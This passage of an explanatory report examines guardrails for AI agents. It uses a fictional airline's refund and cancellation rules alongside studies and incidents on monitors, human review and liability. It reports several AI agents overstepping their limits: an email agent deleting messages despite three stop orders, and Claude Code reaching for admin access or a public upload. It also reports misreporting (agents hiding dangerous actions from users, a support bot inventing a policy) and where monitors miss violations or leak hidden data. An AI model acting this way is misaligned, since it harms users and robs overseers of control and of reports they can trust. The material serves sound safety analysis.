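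ActPlane also interfered wrongly with 18 of the 76 compliant runs. Seventeen of these errors came from rules that a language model had translated too broadly. After one round of corrections, ActPlane correctly handled 26 of the 28 violations it had missed, but the model had received evidence from those same runs, so the result is a poor guide to how ActPlane would perform on new ones.

In another test, Zheng and colleagues gave an agent 361 workplace tasks that tempted it to do something unsafe. Without ActPlane, the agent acted unsafely in 106 of them. ActPlane stopped 78 of these, or 74 percent, but it also intervened in 16 percent of the tasks that the agent would have completed safely. In the other 28 unsafe cases, the harm was in a message, the contents of a file, or a change inside another service, such as a database update.

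When an airline's assistant issues a refund, the change happens inside the booking system, which is a separate service. The kernel on the assistant's machine can record a connection to that system, but the connection looks the same whether the refund is allowed or forbidden. An assistant with six booking functions and no way to run scripts also has few of the indirect routes that ActPlane was built to close. If the airline lets its assistant write and run code, operating-system controls become important because they can stop that code from contacting the booking database directly.

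### Controls on the whole exchange

Millstone, Akidau and colleagues (2026), in *If Agents Were Angels, No Governance Would Be Necessary*, tested a control that applies to both an agent's tool calls and their results. They work at Redpanda Data, which has its own production version of the system. Their software sits between the agent and the company's other programs. It can deny a call, narrow it or hold it for someone's decision. Before the model receives the results, the software can drop records, remove fields or mask text. The data owner sets the maximum that any agent may do, and each agent's own policy can only reduce it.

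The experiment used 71 tasks written for simulated versions of Jira and ServiceNow, two programs that companies use to track problems and requests. Four models attempted the tasks with no data-handling rules, with six rules in the prompt, and with the same six rules plus the boundary. Including some further comparisons, there were 3,621 trials.

| Outcome | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules in the prompt and boundary |
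|---|---|---|---|
| Protected data reached the model | 55.1% | 52.1% | 0.0% |
| Exact protected value in the final answer | 27.5% | 3.7% | 0.2% |
| Forbidden change completed | 8.1% | 5.5% | 0.0% |
| At least one of these failures | 63.3% | 57.6% | 0.2% |
| Requested job done | 83.2% | 79.1% | 60.9% |
| Allowed work done without failure or disclosure | 19.1% | 22.0% | 58.9% |

The instructions affected what the agents wrote much more than what they did. Exact disclosures fell by more than four fifths, but forbidden changes fell by only about a third. An airline that judged its assistant by reading its replies could therefore greatly underestimate how often it issues forbidden refunds.

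The gap between 57.6 and 0.2 percent overstates the typical gain, because some scenarios contributed more tasks than others. When Millstone and colleagues gave every scenario equal weight, the boundary reduced failures by 41.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from 27.7 to 54.9. Excluding 116 trials affected by a fault in the simulated software changed the estimate only to 40.5.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was also tested with a second model that reviewed each message before it was sent. At least one failure occurred in 58.6 percent of those trials, compared with none behind the boundary. This comparison doesn't fairly measure how well the reviewer judges text, because two of the three kinds of failure happen before it receives anything. But it does show that a text check comes too late to stop a forbidden change or keep data away from the model. The reviewer also required 930 additional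 model calls, and some of its refusals replaced useful answers.

Agents finished fewer of the requested tasks with the boundary in place. For 12 of the 71 tasks, the policy required the boundary to deny or hold the request, so agents could not finish them. For another 54, the boundary had to trim the request or the response, and agents finished 71.7 percent of these. The remaining five should have passed through unchanged, which is too few to estimate how often the boundary would obstruct ordinary work.

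It also did not stop agents from working out what it had hidden. In four of 1,065 trials, the agent guessed a protected email address from the person's name and the company's usual address format, then included it in the final answer. In another trial, an agent searched on the hidden email field and used the number of matching records to infer its contents.

A well-placed check also needs the facts that determine whether an action breaks a rule. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies honest requests that break a rule because of information the agent lacks. In a typical case, a user asks the agent to share an onboarding folder with a new engineer, and one file in the folder contains pay guidance restricted to human resources and management. Neither the file's name nor the request reveals the restriction.

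Five models carried out the violation in 54 to 59 of 60 such cases. A filter that examined only the content was correct 68.8 percent of the time, while a check with access to the organization's records was correct 93.0 percent of the time. Wu and Gong built the records and designed the check's rules around the same eight kinds of violation in their test, so a real company with incomplete records should expect lower accuracy. Still, a better model could not have recovered facts missing from its input.

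### People and logs

Human review works best for a few consequential decisions. Kaptein and colleagues doubted that reviewers could keep up with a fleet of agents, and Millstone and colleagues suggest that a company should review its policy when the number of approval requests rises. They also say that a system can safely act on an approval only if the approval expires and applies to one exact request, so that the agent cannot change the amount afterwards. Their released software can hold a call but cannot resume it, so they did not test acting on an approval.

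People can also handle exceptions. Baracaldo describes "break-the-glass" rules in hospitals, which let an emergency doctor open the chart of a patient not assigned to her. An airline could let a supervisor override clause 1 after a death in the customer's family, as long as the system records who did so and why.

Such records should come from the surrounding software, not from the agent. Baracaldo cites an experiment by Jha and colleagues in which agents encountered simulated errors such as a missing file. The agent then did something dangerous in 64.7 percent of these runs, and in more than half of the dangerous runs it never reported this to the user.

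Logs let the airline correct some violations, but not prevent them. It can pay a refund it wrongly refused, but it may be unable to give back a seat that someone else has bought. The survey of application vulnerabilities recommends that sensitive tools support a preview, a confirmation and a way to undo the action. By waiting an hour before releasing a cancelled seat, the airline could restore the booking if the customer complained in that time. Logs also record what employees do, so Millstone and colleagues advise companies to limit who can read them, tell workers what they contain, and keep them out of employment decisions.

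### Assigning the airline's four clauses

Clause 1, the refund window, belongs inside the booking system, which already holds the fare type and booking time. A rule there also covers refunds that result from cabin downgrades, and requests from the website and call-centre staff. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) gives another reason to put simple rules next to the data. It reports that small programs that check a tool call against the database before it runs can raise task success as well as compliance, because they prevent wrong changes that the agent could not recover from.

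The assistant's prompt should still contain the refund rule so that the assistant does not promise a refund that the booking system will refuse. The booking system should give a reason when it refuses, since agents in the ActPlane experiment recovered far more often when they received one.

For clause 2, a check at the tool boundary should require a recorded press of a "confirm" button for that exact cancellation. Yin points out that this record establishes only what the customer intended. A customer can confirm a cancellation even when clause 1 forbids the refund, so the airline needs to check both clauses. Phone calls have no button, so a model judge has to read the transcript and should have the question repeated when the answer is unclear.

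Clause 3 most needs checks on text, because the violation is the reply itself and no earlier control can stop it. The airline can use wording approved by its lawyers for refund rights and have a model judge check the remaining replies against the customer's booking. The judge will miss some misleading replies, so employees should also read a sample of conversations. When they find a misleading promise, the airline can contact the customer and honour it. Training and instructions matter more here than for any other clause, because they reduce the number of misleading replies the judge has to catch.

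Clause 4, equal treatment, needs periodic audits because a violation appears only when someone compares customers, so a check on a single conversation would miss it. Suppose the assistant receives 800 comparable requests to waive a fee, half in English and half in Spanish, and grants 40 percent of the English ones and 25 percent of the Spanish ones. If it treated both groups alike, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one audit in 100,000. With only 40 requests in each language, chance would produce such a gap in about one audit in seven, so a small airline would have to collect several months of data. After finding a real gap, the airline can grant the missing waivers.

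### Whether strict rules need a guardrail at all

One objection to this assignment is that guardrail layers are redundant for strict rules and unreliable for the rest. Programmers can build any rule precise enough to guarantee into the booking system or its access controls, as they have done for decades, and a guardrail can't guarantee a less precise rule.

The first half of the objection is largely right. Baracaldo attributes the deletion of the production database to the operator's reliance on an instruction where an ordinary access rule would have worked. The objection also changes how to read the experiments on τ²-bench, because the benchmark's booking software does not check the airline's cancellation rules. Part of a guard's gain there comes from making checks that a real airline could, and probably should, build into its booking system.

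An airline may still have reasons to put strict rules in a guardrail layer. It may rent its booking system from another company and be unable to change it. It may also want tighter limits for the assistant than for its staff. If call-centre employees can make goodwill refunds and the assistant uses the same login, the booking system will accept goodwill refunds from the assistant too. Millstone and colleagues built their boundary for cases like this, where the login permits more than the job requires. Engineers could call such a check access control or a guardrail, and it would stop the same requests either way. Like any guardrail, it protects the airline only if every refund request from the assistant goes through it.

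The stronger reply to the objection is that some conditions exist only in the conversation. For example, 19 requirements in the τ²-bench airline policy depend on the dialogue, which a booking system normally doesn't receive. Where a button or a login cannot record the fact, some software has to read what the customer wrote and pass the result on in a form that a rule can use.

*NOMOS* (2026) describes a design between a pure rule and a pure judge. It compiles a written policy into rules for tool calls, and a gate checks those rules using only facts from real tool results and the user's own messages. An assistant therefore cannot satisfy a rule by writing that the customer agreed.

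Suppose the airline refunds insured passengers who cancel because they are ill. The cancellation function has a field for the reason, which the assistant fills in. The booking system can check that the passenger has insurance and that the field contains "illness", but it cannot check whether she mentioned being ill. A guardrail that reads the dialogue can compare the field with her messages and catch an assistant that entered "illness" when her plans had simply changed, though it may sometimes misinterpret what she wrote. If she lies about being ill, the guardrail won't detect it, and the airline will need a doctor's note, just as it would if she had called an employee.

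## What deployed applications show

The fictional airline's third clause, which forbids misleading customers about their rights, resembles a rule that a real airline broke. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal decided a small claim about a chatbot that described a refund the airline did not offer. Two later failures, at a software company and in one person's inbox, are also publicly documented. Nobody has rerun these conversations with a check attached, so we can only infer what a check would have caught.

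### Air Canada's bereavement fares

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and the same day Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. The site's chatbot replied that customers who had "already travelled" could claim the reduced bereavement fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The reply linked to a page where the airline excluded claims made after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price flights for C$1,630.36 and applied for the reduction on 17 November. In February 2023 an employee conceded that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still didn't pay.

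Air Canada followed its refund policy, so a check on tool calls would have had nothing to stop. The violation was in the chatbot's reply, which contradicted the linked page on whether a customer can claim after travelling. A check that compared the reply with the current version of that page would probably have caught the contradiction. If the chatbot and the check had both relied on an outdated copy of the policy, the reply would have passed.

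The decision mentions no guardrail, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) treats the case as an example of a model inventing a policy to fill a gap in its knowledge, but the decision does not establish that. The conversation took place before ChatGPT's release, and an employee may have written the sentence in advance. If so, restricting the chatbot to approved wording would not have prevented the mistake, because the approved wording would have contained it. Someone would have had to check the chatbot's text against the website before publishing it.

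### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in AI assistant, found that switching between devices logged them out. As Fortune reported, one of them contacted customer support, and a bot called "Sam" replied by email that the logouts were expected under a new login policy. The company had no such policy. eWeek quotes the email as describing one device per subscription as a core security feature.

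Some users had already reported cancelling by the time Cursor cofounder Michael Truell corrected the answer on Reddit. In posts quoted in Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy*, he described AI replies as a "first filter" for support email. The company refunded the user, began labelling AI replies, and traced the logouts to a race condition, a fault that depends on the order in which operations finish. No person checked the emails from Sam, the support bot, before they went out, and it is unclear from the public accounts whether any software did.

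This error would have been harder to catch than Air Canada's. The chatbot in Moffatt's case contradicted a published rule, whereas Sam made up a rule on a subject the company may never have written about. A check that blocks only contradictions would probably have let the email through. A stricter check, which blocks any statement of policy without a supporting passage, would have stopped it. But unless Cursor's documents said that customers could use several machines, the stricter check would have stopped the correct answer too. Sending the question to an employee was the best option, since the bot could not have known about the race condition.

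### The email agent

Summer Yue, director of alignment at Meta, tried out OpenClaw, an open-source agent, on a test inbox for weeks before connecting it to her main inbox in February 2026. According to her posts, reproduced in Willison (2026), she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete and told it not to act until she said so. It then ran commands to trash everything older than 15 February that was not on its keep list. Between 6:00 and 6:03 p.m. she asked from her phone what it was doing and told it three times to stop. The agent carried on, and she had to run to the computer that hosted it.

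Goldman (2026) reports that the agent deleted the entire inbox. TechRadar's *Enterprise AI governance cannot live in a prompt*, an opinion piece by an employee of the AI company Kore.ai, instead reports that it deleted or archived over 200 emails.

Yue believes that her instruction was lost through compaction, in which the agent's software condenses older parts of a conversation to make room for new text. Her main inbox was much larger than the test one. The diagnosis is plausible, but she was not certain of it. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she had earlier deleted every "be proactive" instruction she could find in the agent's files and wondered whether she had missed one. The TechRadar piece adds that the agent, when asked afterwards, replied that it remembered her instruction, but a model's report about its own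 past behaviour is weak evidence either way.

The agent broke the equivalent of clause 2, which requires confirmation before an irreversible act. As far as the accounts show, that rule existed only as text in the conversation, which is what Baracaldo means by "Pretty Please" enforcement. A check at the tool boundary that required a recorded approval would have blocked the deletions whatever the model had lost, because the record would have been outside the conversation. Since the agent ran general shell commands, the check would have had to recognise a deletion inside a command. A login that could read mail but not delete it would have been simpler, since Yue had asked only for suggestions.

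A model judge that received the condensed conversation would have been missing the same instruction as the agent, and might also have failed. A judge that received all of Yue's messages would have had the instruction and three orders to stop.

### Error rates for a guard in daily use

Anthropic has published error rates for a judge that reviews the actions of Claude Code, its coding agent. Claude Code originally asked the user before running a command or changing a file, and according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93 percent of these requests. In auto mode, a language model decides instead. Anthropic calls it a classifier, but it works like a model judge, with a written prompt of more than 20 default block rules that customers can extend. It receives the user's messages and the proposed tool calls, but the software removes the agent's own messages so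 that the agent cannot persuade the judge to approve an action.

Ordinary rules first let through harmless actions such as reading files. The judge, instructed to lean towards blocking, then gives a quick yes or no on the rest. It reconsiders only the actions it flagged, this time with step-by-step reasoning. The table combines the figures in that post with later ones from Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026).

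| Test cases | Number | Dangerous actions missed | Harmless actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calls by Anthropic employees | 10,000 | Not measured | 0.4% |
| Overreaching actions from real employee sessions | 52 | 17% | Not measured |
| Generated attempts to leak data | 1,000 | 5.7% | Not measured |
| Dangerous commands shown to paid testers | 1,053 | 11% | Not measured |
| Attacks by Apollo Research, a safety company, after fixes | Not given | 7% | Not measured |

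The 17 percent figure is the closest to a miss rate on real violations, and Anthropic calls it "the honest number". It is also the least precise, because it rests on about nine misses in 52 cases, which gives a 95 percent interval of roughly 9 to 30 percent. The 52 cases came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards, so the set excludes overreach that nobody noticed. Neither this set nor the 10,000 ordinary calls gives the base rate of violations.

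In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the judge recognised that an action was dangerous but wrongly decided that the user had consented to it. For example, a user who asks the agent to "clean up" a proposed code change has not agreed to a force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. The problem that makes clause 2 hard in theory therefore also causes most of the known failures in a working system. Anthropic tried to fix it by rewording the prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

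Anthropic also tested a judge that received only the tool calls. It missed the fewest dangerous actions, but it blocked actions that users had plainly asked for, much as Kang and colleagues' judge did when it did not receive the dialogue.

The second round of reasoning blocks far fewer ordinary actions but misses more overreaching ones. The quick pass alone missed 6.6 percent of overreaching actions and blocked 8.5 percent of ordinary ones. If 100 of 100,000 actions were overreaching, the quick pass would let about 7 of them through and wrongly block about 8,500 others, while the full process would let 17 through and wrongly block about 400. Anthropic accepted this trade, which may suit programmers who can undo most mistakes, but it still recommends that people review changes to critical infrastructure themselves.

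Results can be much worse on harder requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?*, a second-hand summary, cites an 81 percent miss rate from an outside test of deliberately ambiguous requests.

### The same commands in front of people

For the later post, a research vendor ran a study with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through each coding session, the vendor replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 143 of these commands, or 13.6 percent, while auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Among testers who had already answered 50 or more requests, only about 5 percent refused.

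Yang had no data on the share of violations that a human reviewer wrongly approves, which was 86 percent in this study. The testers did worse on the 116 commands that the judge missed, which matter most to a combined system. They refused only six of those, or about 5 percent. If the testers and the judge had failed independently, the testers would have refused about 16. Placing a reviewer like these testers behind the judge would have added almost nothing.

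The testers were working on someone else's code in a test environment, so they had little at stake. Reviewers also pay more attention to some requests than to others. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code proposes but only 3 percent of its individual permission requests.

Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety pipeline had flagged for review. A model graded how much harm each session contained and whether the user had asked for it. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those with auto mode. These percentages apply only to flagged sessions. Users also chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

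Another company, Trajectory Labs, made 720 attempts to attack each of three Claude models in auto mode with planted instructions, and none succeeded. But only 0.09 percent of attempts, about two in 2,160, succeeded when the models ran with no approval step, so the guard had almost nothing to stop.

### Who answers for a chatbot's statements

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The Civil Resolution Tribunal read this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". The tribunal held that the chatbot is part of the airline's website and that the airline is responsible for everything on the site.

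Moffatt won on negligent misrepresentation, which required showing that the airline owed a duty of care, that it negligently made a misleading statement, that Moffatt reasonably relied on the statement, and that this caused a loss. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay $812.02, of which $650.88 was damages and the rest interest and fees. The airline was liable despite the link to the correct page, because it could not explain why customers should check one part of its website against another. The airline also relied on terms in its contract with passengers but never filed them, so the tribunal did not decide whether those terms could have protected it.

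Lawyers and the trade press disagree about how far this ruling reaches. Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, calls it an incremental step from earlier law on pre-programmed tools. Hedley (2024), in a message to other law academics titled *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, calls it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. PYMNTS concludes that courts, regulators and insurers now agree that a company "owns what its model said". One small-claims case is weak support for that conclusion, and PYMNTS reports no lawsuit over Cursor's bot.

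A 2026 legal analysis published by Mondaq also notes that the ruling does not bind American courts, and discusses when a customer can reasonably rely on a chatbot. If the operator shows that the chatbot had no authority to waive a fee, that may settle whether the contract changed, but the customer may still have a claim for being misled. Much depends on where the operator chose to put the chatbot. One that gives office hours on a public page invites less reliance than one inside a customer's account that addresses her by name and states her payment deadline. A general warning that answers may contain errors is one factor among several, and it carries less weight if the chatbot gives unqualified answers and the customer can hardly reach a person.

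The same analysis describes a failure that no check on replies would catch. A bank customer writes "that transfer was not mine", and the chatbot answers politely and accurately but does not pass the message on. Under Regulation E, the US rule on electronic transfers, a bank that receives a qualifying notice of an error, which can be oral, must follow a set procedure. Whether a chat message qualifies depends on its content, the channel and what the bank has told its customers. For duties like this, the useful check is one that recognises the notice in the incoming message and sends it to the right department.

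Financial regulators focus on the firm's supervision. FINRA, which oversees American brokerage firms, released its 2026 oversight report on 9 December 2025 (Covington, 2025). *GenAI*, the report's section on generative AI, states that existing rules apply to the technology as they do to any other. Rule 3110 requires a supervisory system that is "reasonably designed" for the firm's business. Covington, a law firm, adds that a chatbot's messages may count as the firm's own communications, in which case the firm would have to review and keep them.

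FINRA suggests that firms log prompts and outputs, record which model version they used and when, and have people regularly check for errors. It lists guardrails that restrict what agents do among the things firms "may wish to consider", but it doesn't require them or promise that a firm using them has met its duties. Another FINRA publication, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, warns that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that ordinary supervision relies on.

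### Whether a guardrail changes liability

No court or tribunal appears to have decided whether a guardrail layer reduces an operator's liability. Air Canada offered no evidence of any precautions, so the question did not come up in Moffatt's case. The answer probably depends on the type of claim.

The standard in Moffatt's case was reasonable care. An airline with a tested check, a measured miss rate and a record of fixing errors could argue that it had taken such care even though one false reply got through. The words "reasonably designed" in Rule 3110 leave room for a similar argument. Both arguments would be weaker if the check had an obvious gap, for example if it never compared replies about refunds with the refund policy. The operator's care may not matter if the claim is that the chatbot made a binding promise or that a customer's message started a legal deadline.

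A guardrail's records could also be used against the operator. Suppose the airline runs a log-only check on replies, and it flags 40 false refund promises over three months. If nobody acts on them, the next customer given a false promise has written proof that the airline could have known about the problem. Nobody seems to have tested this argument in court either, but it follows from any standard based on what a careful company would have done.

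### What incident records leave out

The AI Incident Database, a public database of AI failures, lists the email agent's case as *Incident 1542* (2026). Its editors created the entry from a single news report on 18 June, almost four months after the event. According to the entry, the agent "attempted" to delete emails, while in other accounts it deleted hundreds or all of them. Records this thin can establish that a kind of failure happens, but usually not which controls were running at the time.

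All three cases became public for reasons unrelated to how common such failures are. Moffatt pursued an $880 claim without a lawyer. Cursor's customers are programmers who compared their experiences on Reddit and Hacker News. Yue's job made her story news, and her posts drew nearly ten million views. A customer who believes a false answer about her refund has no reason to complain, and one who is treated worse than someone else is unlikely to find out.

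The number of public incidents is therefore a poor guide to the number of violations. In the earlier example, a guard let 100 violations through each month. If one in a thousand violations becomes public, the airline would have an incident about every ten months. Without the guard, it would have 1,000 violations and one incident a month. But an unguarded airline whose customers complained a tenth as often would also have an incident about every ten months. Comparing the two airlines would require the number of conversations and the share of violations that customers report, and neither figure is available for any of the three cases.

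Violations that a check prevented appear in these records only if the operator publishes them. Anthropic describes three. In one, Claude Code could not upload a report to an internal drive, so it tried to put it on a public code-sharing site. In another, it tried to kill processes across roughly two thousand pods (groups of running programs), which would have destroyed training jobs in progress. In the third, someone asked for read-only access to billing data, and the agent tried to use a role with full administrative control. These examples show that the guard stops real mistakes, but a company will naturally pick its most striking ones.

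Counts of blocked actions can overstate a guardrail's effect because they include false alarms. Anthropic reports that about 10 percent of sessions at Gusto, one of its customers, contain at least one denial, and presents this as evidence that auto mode is effective. With a false alarm rate of 0.4 percent per action, a session of 26 actions has about a 10 percent chance of at least one false alarm (1 − 0.996²⁶). False alarms alone could therefore produce Gusto's figure if its sessions are about that long.

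## Whether visible guardrails create false assurance

False assurance means trusting a control to do more than it does. A reader who takes Gusto's denials as proof that auto mode works will trust it more than the figure justifies. *Addressing Trust in AI Systems through Education* (2026) calls the general problem overtrust, and contrasts it with calibrated trust, where people's confidence in a system matches what it can do.

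Suppose a manager at the airline believes that the guard misses 1 percent of violations when it misses 10 percent. With 1,000 violations a month, she expects 10 to get through, but 100 do. The same guard would give her no false assurance if she knew its actual miss rate.

Guardrails could produce false assurance in at least three ways. A buyer can misread a vendor's claim. An employee can review the assistant's work less carefully because software has already checked it. And a manager can give the assistant more authority, such as a higher refund limit, than she would have without the guardrail.

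### Amazon's 99 percent

AWS's announcement *Automated Reasoning checks is now available in Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* (6 August 2025) promises "up to 99% accuracy at detecting correct responses" from language models. It also promises "provable assurance" in detecting hallucinations (made-up statements) and "mathematically rigorous guarantees" that replies follow defined business rules.

In the published test by An and colleagues, most of whom work at AWS, the checker confirmed only 14.9 percent of correct statements. Its reported figure above 99 percent counted only wrong approvals as errors, but a buyer could easily take it to mean that the checks recognise 99 of every 100 correct replies. If missed approvals also count as errors, as they do in ordinary accuracy, the checker was right in 717 of 1,689 decisions (169 + 548), or about 42 percent.

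The announcement does not describe a test, so its 99 percent figure may come from a different experiment. "Up to" also makes the figure a maximum, so a product could satisfy the claim by reaching 99 percent once.

"Provable" is accurate only for the solver's step, since language models write the rules and translate the replies. The announcement omits this and the limits given in AWS's documentation, including that the checks do not detect prompt injection. "Defined business rules" covers only rules that someone has formalized, though a compliance officer might take it to mean the whole written policy.

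In An and colleagues' test, the checker wrongly approved 10 of 558 incorrect statements, or 1.8 percent. If an airline's replies resembled the test statements and it sent only those the checker marked Valid, it could expect few wrong promises to get through, but it would also hold back 85 percent of its correct replies. That might be acceptable when an employee can finish the reply, but not for a chatbot that has to answer on its own.

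### How people respond to the word "verified"

People have misread assurance marks before. *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (Tausch, Wischnewski and colleagues, 2025) cites a 1999 study of a seal for online shops. The seal covered a shop's business and security practices, but it raised customers' expectations of the products.

Tausch and colleagues then tested whether a claim of mathematical proof raises trust. They asked 520 people to imagine inheriting €100,000 and decide how much of it to entrust to an investment advisor. One group got a software advisor with no information about its quality, a second got a certified software advisor, a third got a software advisor described as mathematically proven to work correctly, and a fourth got a certified human advisor.

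| Software advisor | Average trust (1 to 5) | Average amount entrusted | Felt understanding of the advisor (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No information | 3.16 | €51,673 | 2.95 |
| Certified | 3.06 | €54,454 | 3.16 |
| Formally verified | 3.04 | €56,020 | 3.30 |

The differences in trust and money could easily be due to chance. The median amount was €15,000 higher for the verified advisor than for the other two, which Tausch and colleagues treat as a hint of an effect, but a rank-based test did not confirm it (p = 0.42). The verified label did make participants feel they understood the advisor better, although it gives very little information about how the advisor picks investments.

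The experiment provides little evidence that a label alone makes ordinary customers overconfident. However, the money was imaginary, and the study did not explain formal verification at length. A company that has seen a vendor's presentation may respond differently.

The advisor's results affected trust far more than labels did. Participants who learned that the advisor had earned 10 percent a year trusted it much more than those who learned that it had lost 3 percent, even though the text gave market conditions as part of the reason. The airline's managers could make the same mistake by crediting the guard for a quiet month, when customers may just not have complained.

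### Reading the rules instead of the claim

Buyers can read a guardrail's rules instead of relying on its marketing, but rules in a formal language are hard to read correctly. In *Neurosymbolic Characterization for Reliable Access Control Policy Analysis*, Vatsa, Hall and Eiers (2026) tested 41 graduate students and software engineers on cloud access policies, which determine who may open which files. In one task, participants compared a policy with a new version that looked different but allowed exactly the same access. Only 16 of the 41 (39 percent) recognised that the new version had not removed any access.

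The participants then repeated the task with PolicySummarizer, a tool that concisely describes what a policy allows. It computes an exact description of all permitted file paths, which can run to thousands of characters, and a language model shortens it. Software then measures how much the two versions overlap, counting paths up to a fixed length. If the overlap is below a threshold set by the user, the tool returns the exact version.

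With the tool, 38 of the 41 (93 percent) answered correctly. Their average confidence on the policy comparison also rose from 2.8 to 4.0 out of 5, which was justified because they were right more often.

All participants did the task without the tool first, so practice may explain part of the gain. Vatsa and colleagues estimate that practice alone would have produced at most about 29 correct answers, but they base this on the second attempts of only 12 people. They did not test whether participants would notice when a summary was wrong, which is when extra confidence would be harmful.

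The paper also gives a reason to distrust explanations that a language model writes unaided. Reasoning models described policies consistently but correctly predicted only 59 to 68 percent of access decisions, where guessing would have got half right. If the airline's manager asks a chatbot what the refund rule allows, she may get a fluent but wrong answer.

The study was about file access, not guardrails, but the airline could use the same method. Someone who reads the code for clause 1 may not notice that it ignores travel certificates. Using the rules to compute a list of every way the assistant can return money to a customer would make the gap obvious.

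### Reviewers who work behind a check

Automation bias is the tendency to rely too much on automated output and discount evidence against it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow a wrong recommendation, from errors of omission, in which they miss something the system did not flag. An employee who reads conversations that the guard has passed is mainly at risk of errors of omission.

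The general evidence on automation bias is mixed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people labelled data with AI suggestions and were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when doing so took extra effort. A review, *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025), counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. In those four studies, experts did tasks from their own work, so the airline's experienced staff may be less prone to the bias than online volunteers.

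*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people from the US Military Academy with the general public and found that both groups rejected correct AI advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. But the only form of automation bias it measured was commission, or following wrong advice, so its results do not predict how a reviewer treats a conversation that no check has flagged.

A field study addresses that question more directly. In *Safety Nudges*, Elangovan, Wedgwood and colleagues (2026) gave 45 frequent chatbot users a browser extension in which a separate language model checked every reply. The extension ran invisibly for the first week. In the second week, it displayed under each reply either "No issues detected" or the number of problems it had found.

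The green "No issues detected" label was weaker evidence than it looked. On 100 conversations the researchers had labelled, the checker agreed with them about whether there was a problem 75 percent of the time. A second person agreed 71 percent of the time, so the task is partly subjective. The 75 percent is also somewhat optimistic because the researchers used the same conversations to choose the best of ten prompts.

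With the checker visible, participants rated chatbot replies as correct less often, but their overall trust hardly changed. They also reported doing less of all five kinds of checking in the survey, such as verifying facts elsewhere. Only the drop in seeking other viewpoints, from 3.64 to 2.93 on a five-point scale, was clearly larger than chance. Trust rose for five participants, four of whom attributed this to reassurance from the checker or to the absence of flags on replies. One felt "more comfortable trusting responses that were not flagged."

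That is false assurance as defined here, but the study observed it in only a handful of people and had no control group, so something else may have changed between the two weeks. Elangovan and colleagues also analysed how participants responded to replies the checker had flagged, but not whether they challenged unflagged replies less, which would be the direct test. Warnings can have a similar side effect. In *Are You Sure?*, a study of 303 people working with manipulated agents, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) report that security warnings often increased trust in the agent.

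*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports a controlled comparison with 113 people who had no professional software background. Each person supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved actions one at a time, a second had a model review them, and a third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

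The group with standing rules had the weakest protection. Its rate of blocking overreach was 20.1 percentage points lower than that of the group that approved each action (95 percent interval 8.1 to 32.1), and 14.5 points lower than that of automated review. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went through.

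Writing the rules may have made these people less watchful, but Yan did not measure their confidence, and the three designs differ in several ways. Approving too much also does not show that reviewers felt assured. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on software practitioners' permission decisions, suggests that repeated approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) found 80 cases of automatic approval in 290 reports about agents and files, and attributes them to users facing hundreds of prompts per session. An airline would need a different remedy for each cause, such as fewer requests for tired reviewers or better information for overconfident ones.

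### Authority that grows with the guard

Risk compensation means taking more risk because a safety measure is in place. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) summarises a review from 2000 that found the effect in some settings but not others. The effect depends on how visible the measure is, how effective people think it is, whether they have a reason to change their behaviour, and how much control they have.

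A guardrail seems to meet all four conditions. The manager sees on a dashboard what it blocks, believes it works, saves money if the assistant handles more requests, and sets the limits herself. But nearly all the research is about injury and health, where people risk their own safety, whereas a manager's decision mostly puts the company and its customers at risk.

Companies give agents more freedom when a control exists. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Anthropic reports that Claude Code asks for permission 84 percent less often when it runs in a sandbox, a restricted environment that limits what it can reach. This can be sensible because the sandbox limits the damage. It is a mistake only when the agent gets more authority than the control can handle.

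Suppose the assistant would issue 1,000 forbidden refunds a month without a guard, averaging $100 each, a loss of $100,000. A guard that misses 10 percent of them cuts the loss to $10,000. The manager believes the guard misses 1 percent, so she raises the refund limit, and the average forbidden refund rises to $2,000. She expects to lose 10 × $2,000, or $20,000. The actual loss is 100 × $2,000, or $200,000, twice what the airline would have lost with no guard and the old limit.

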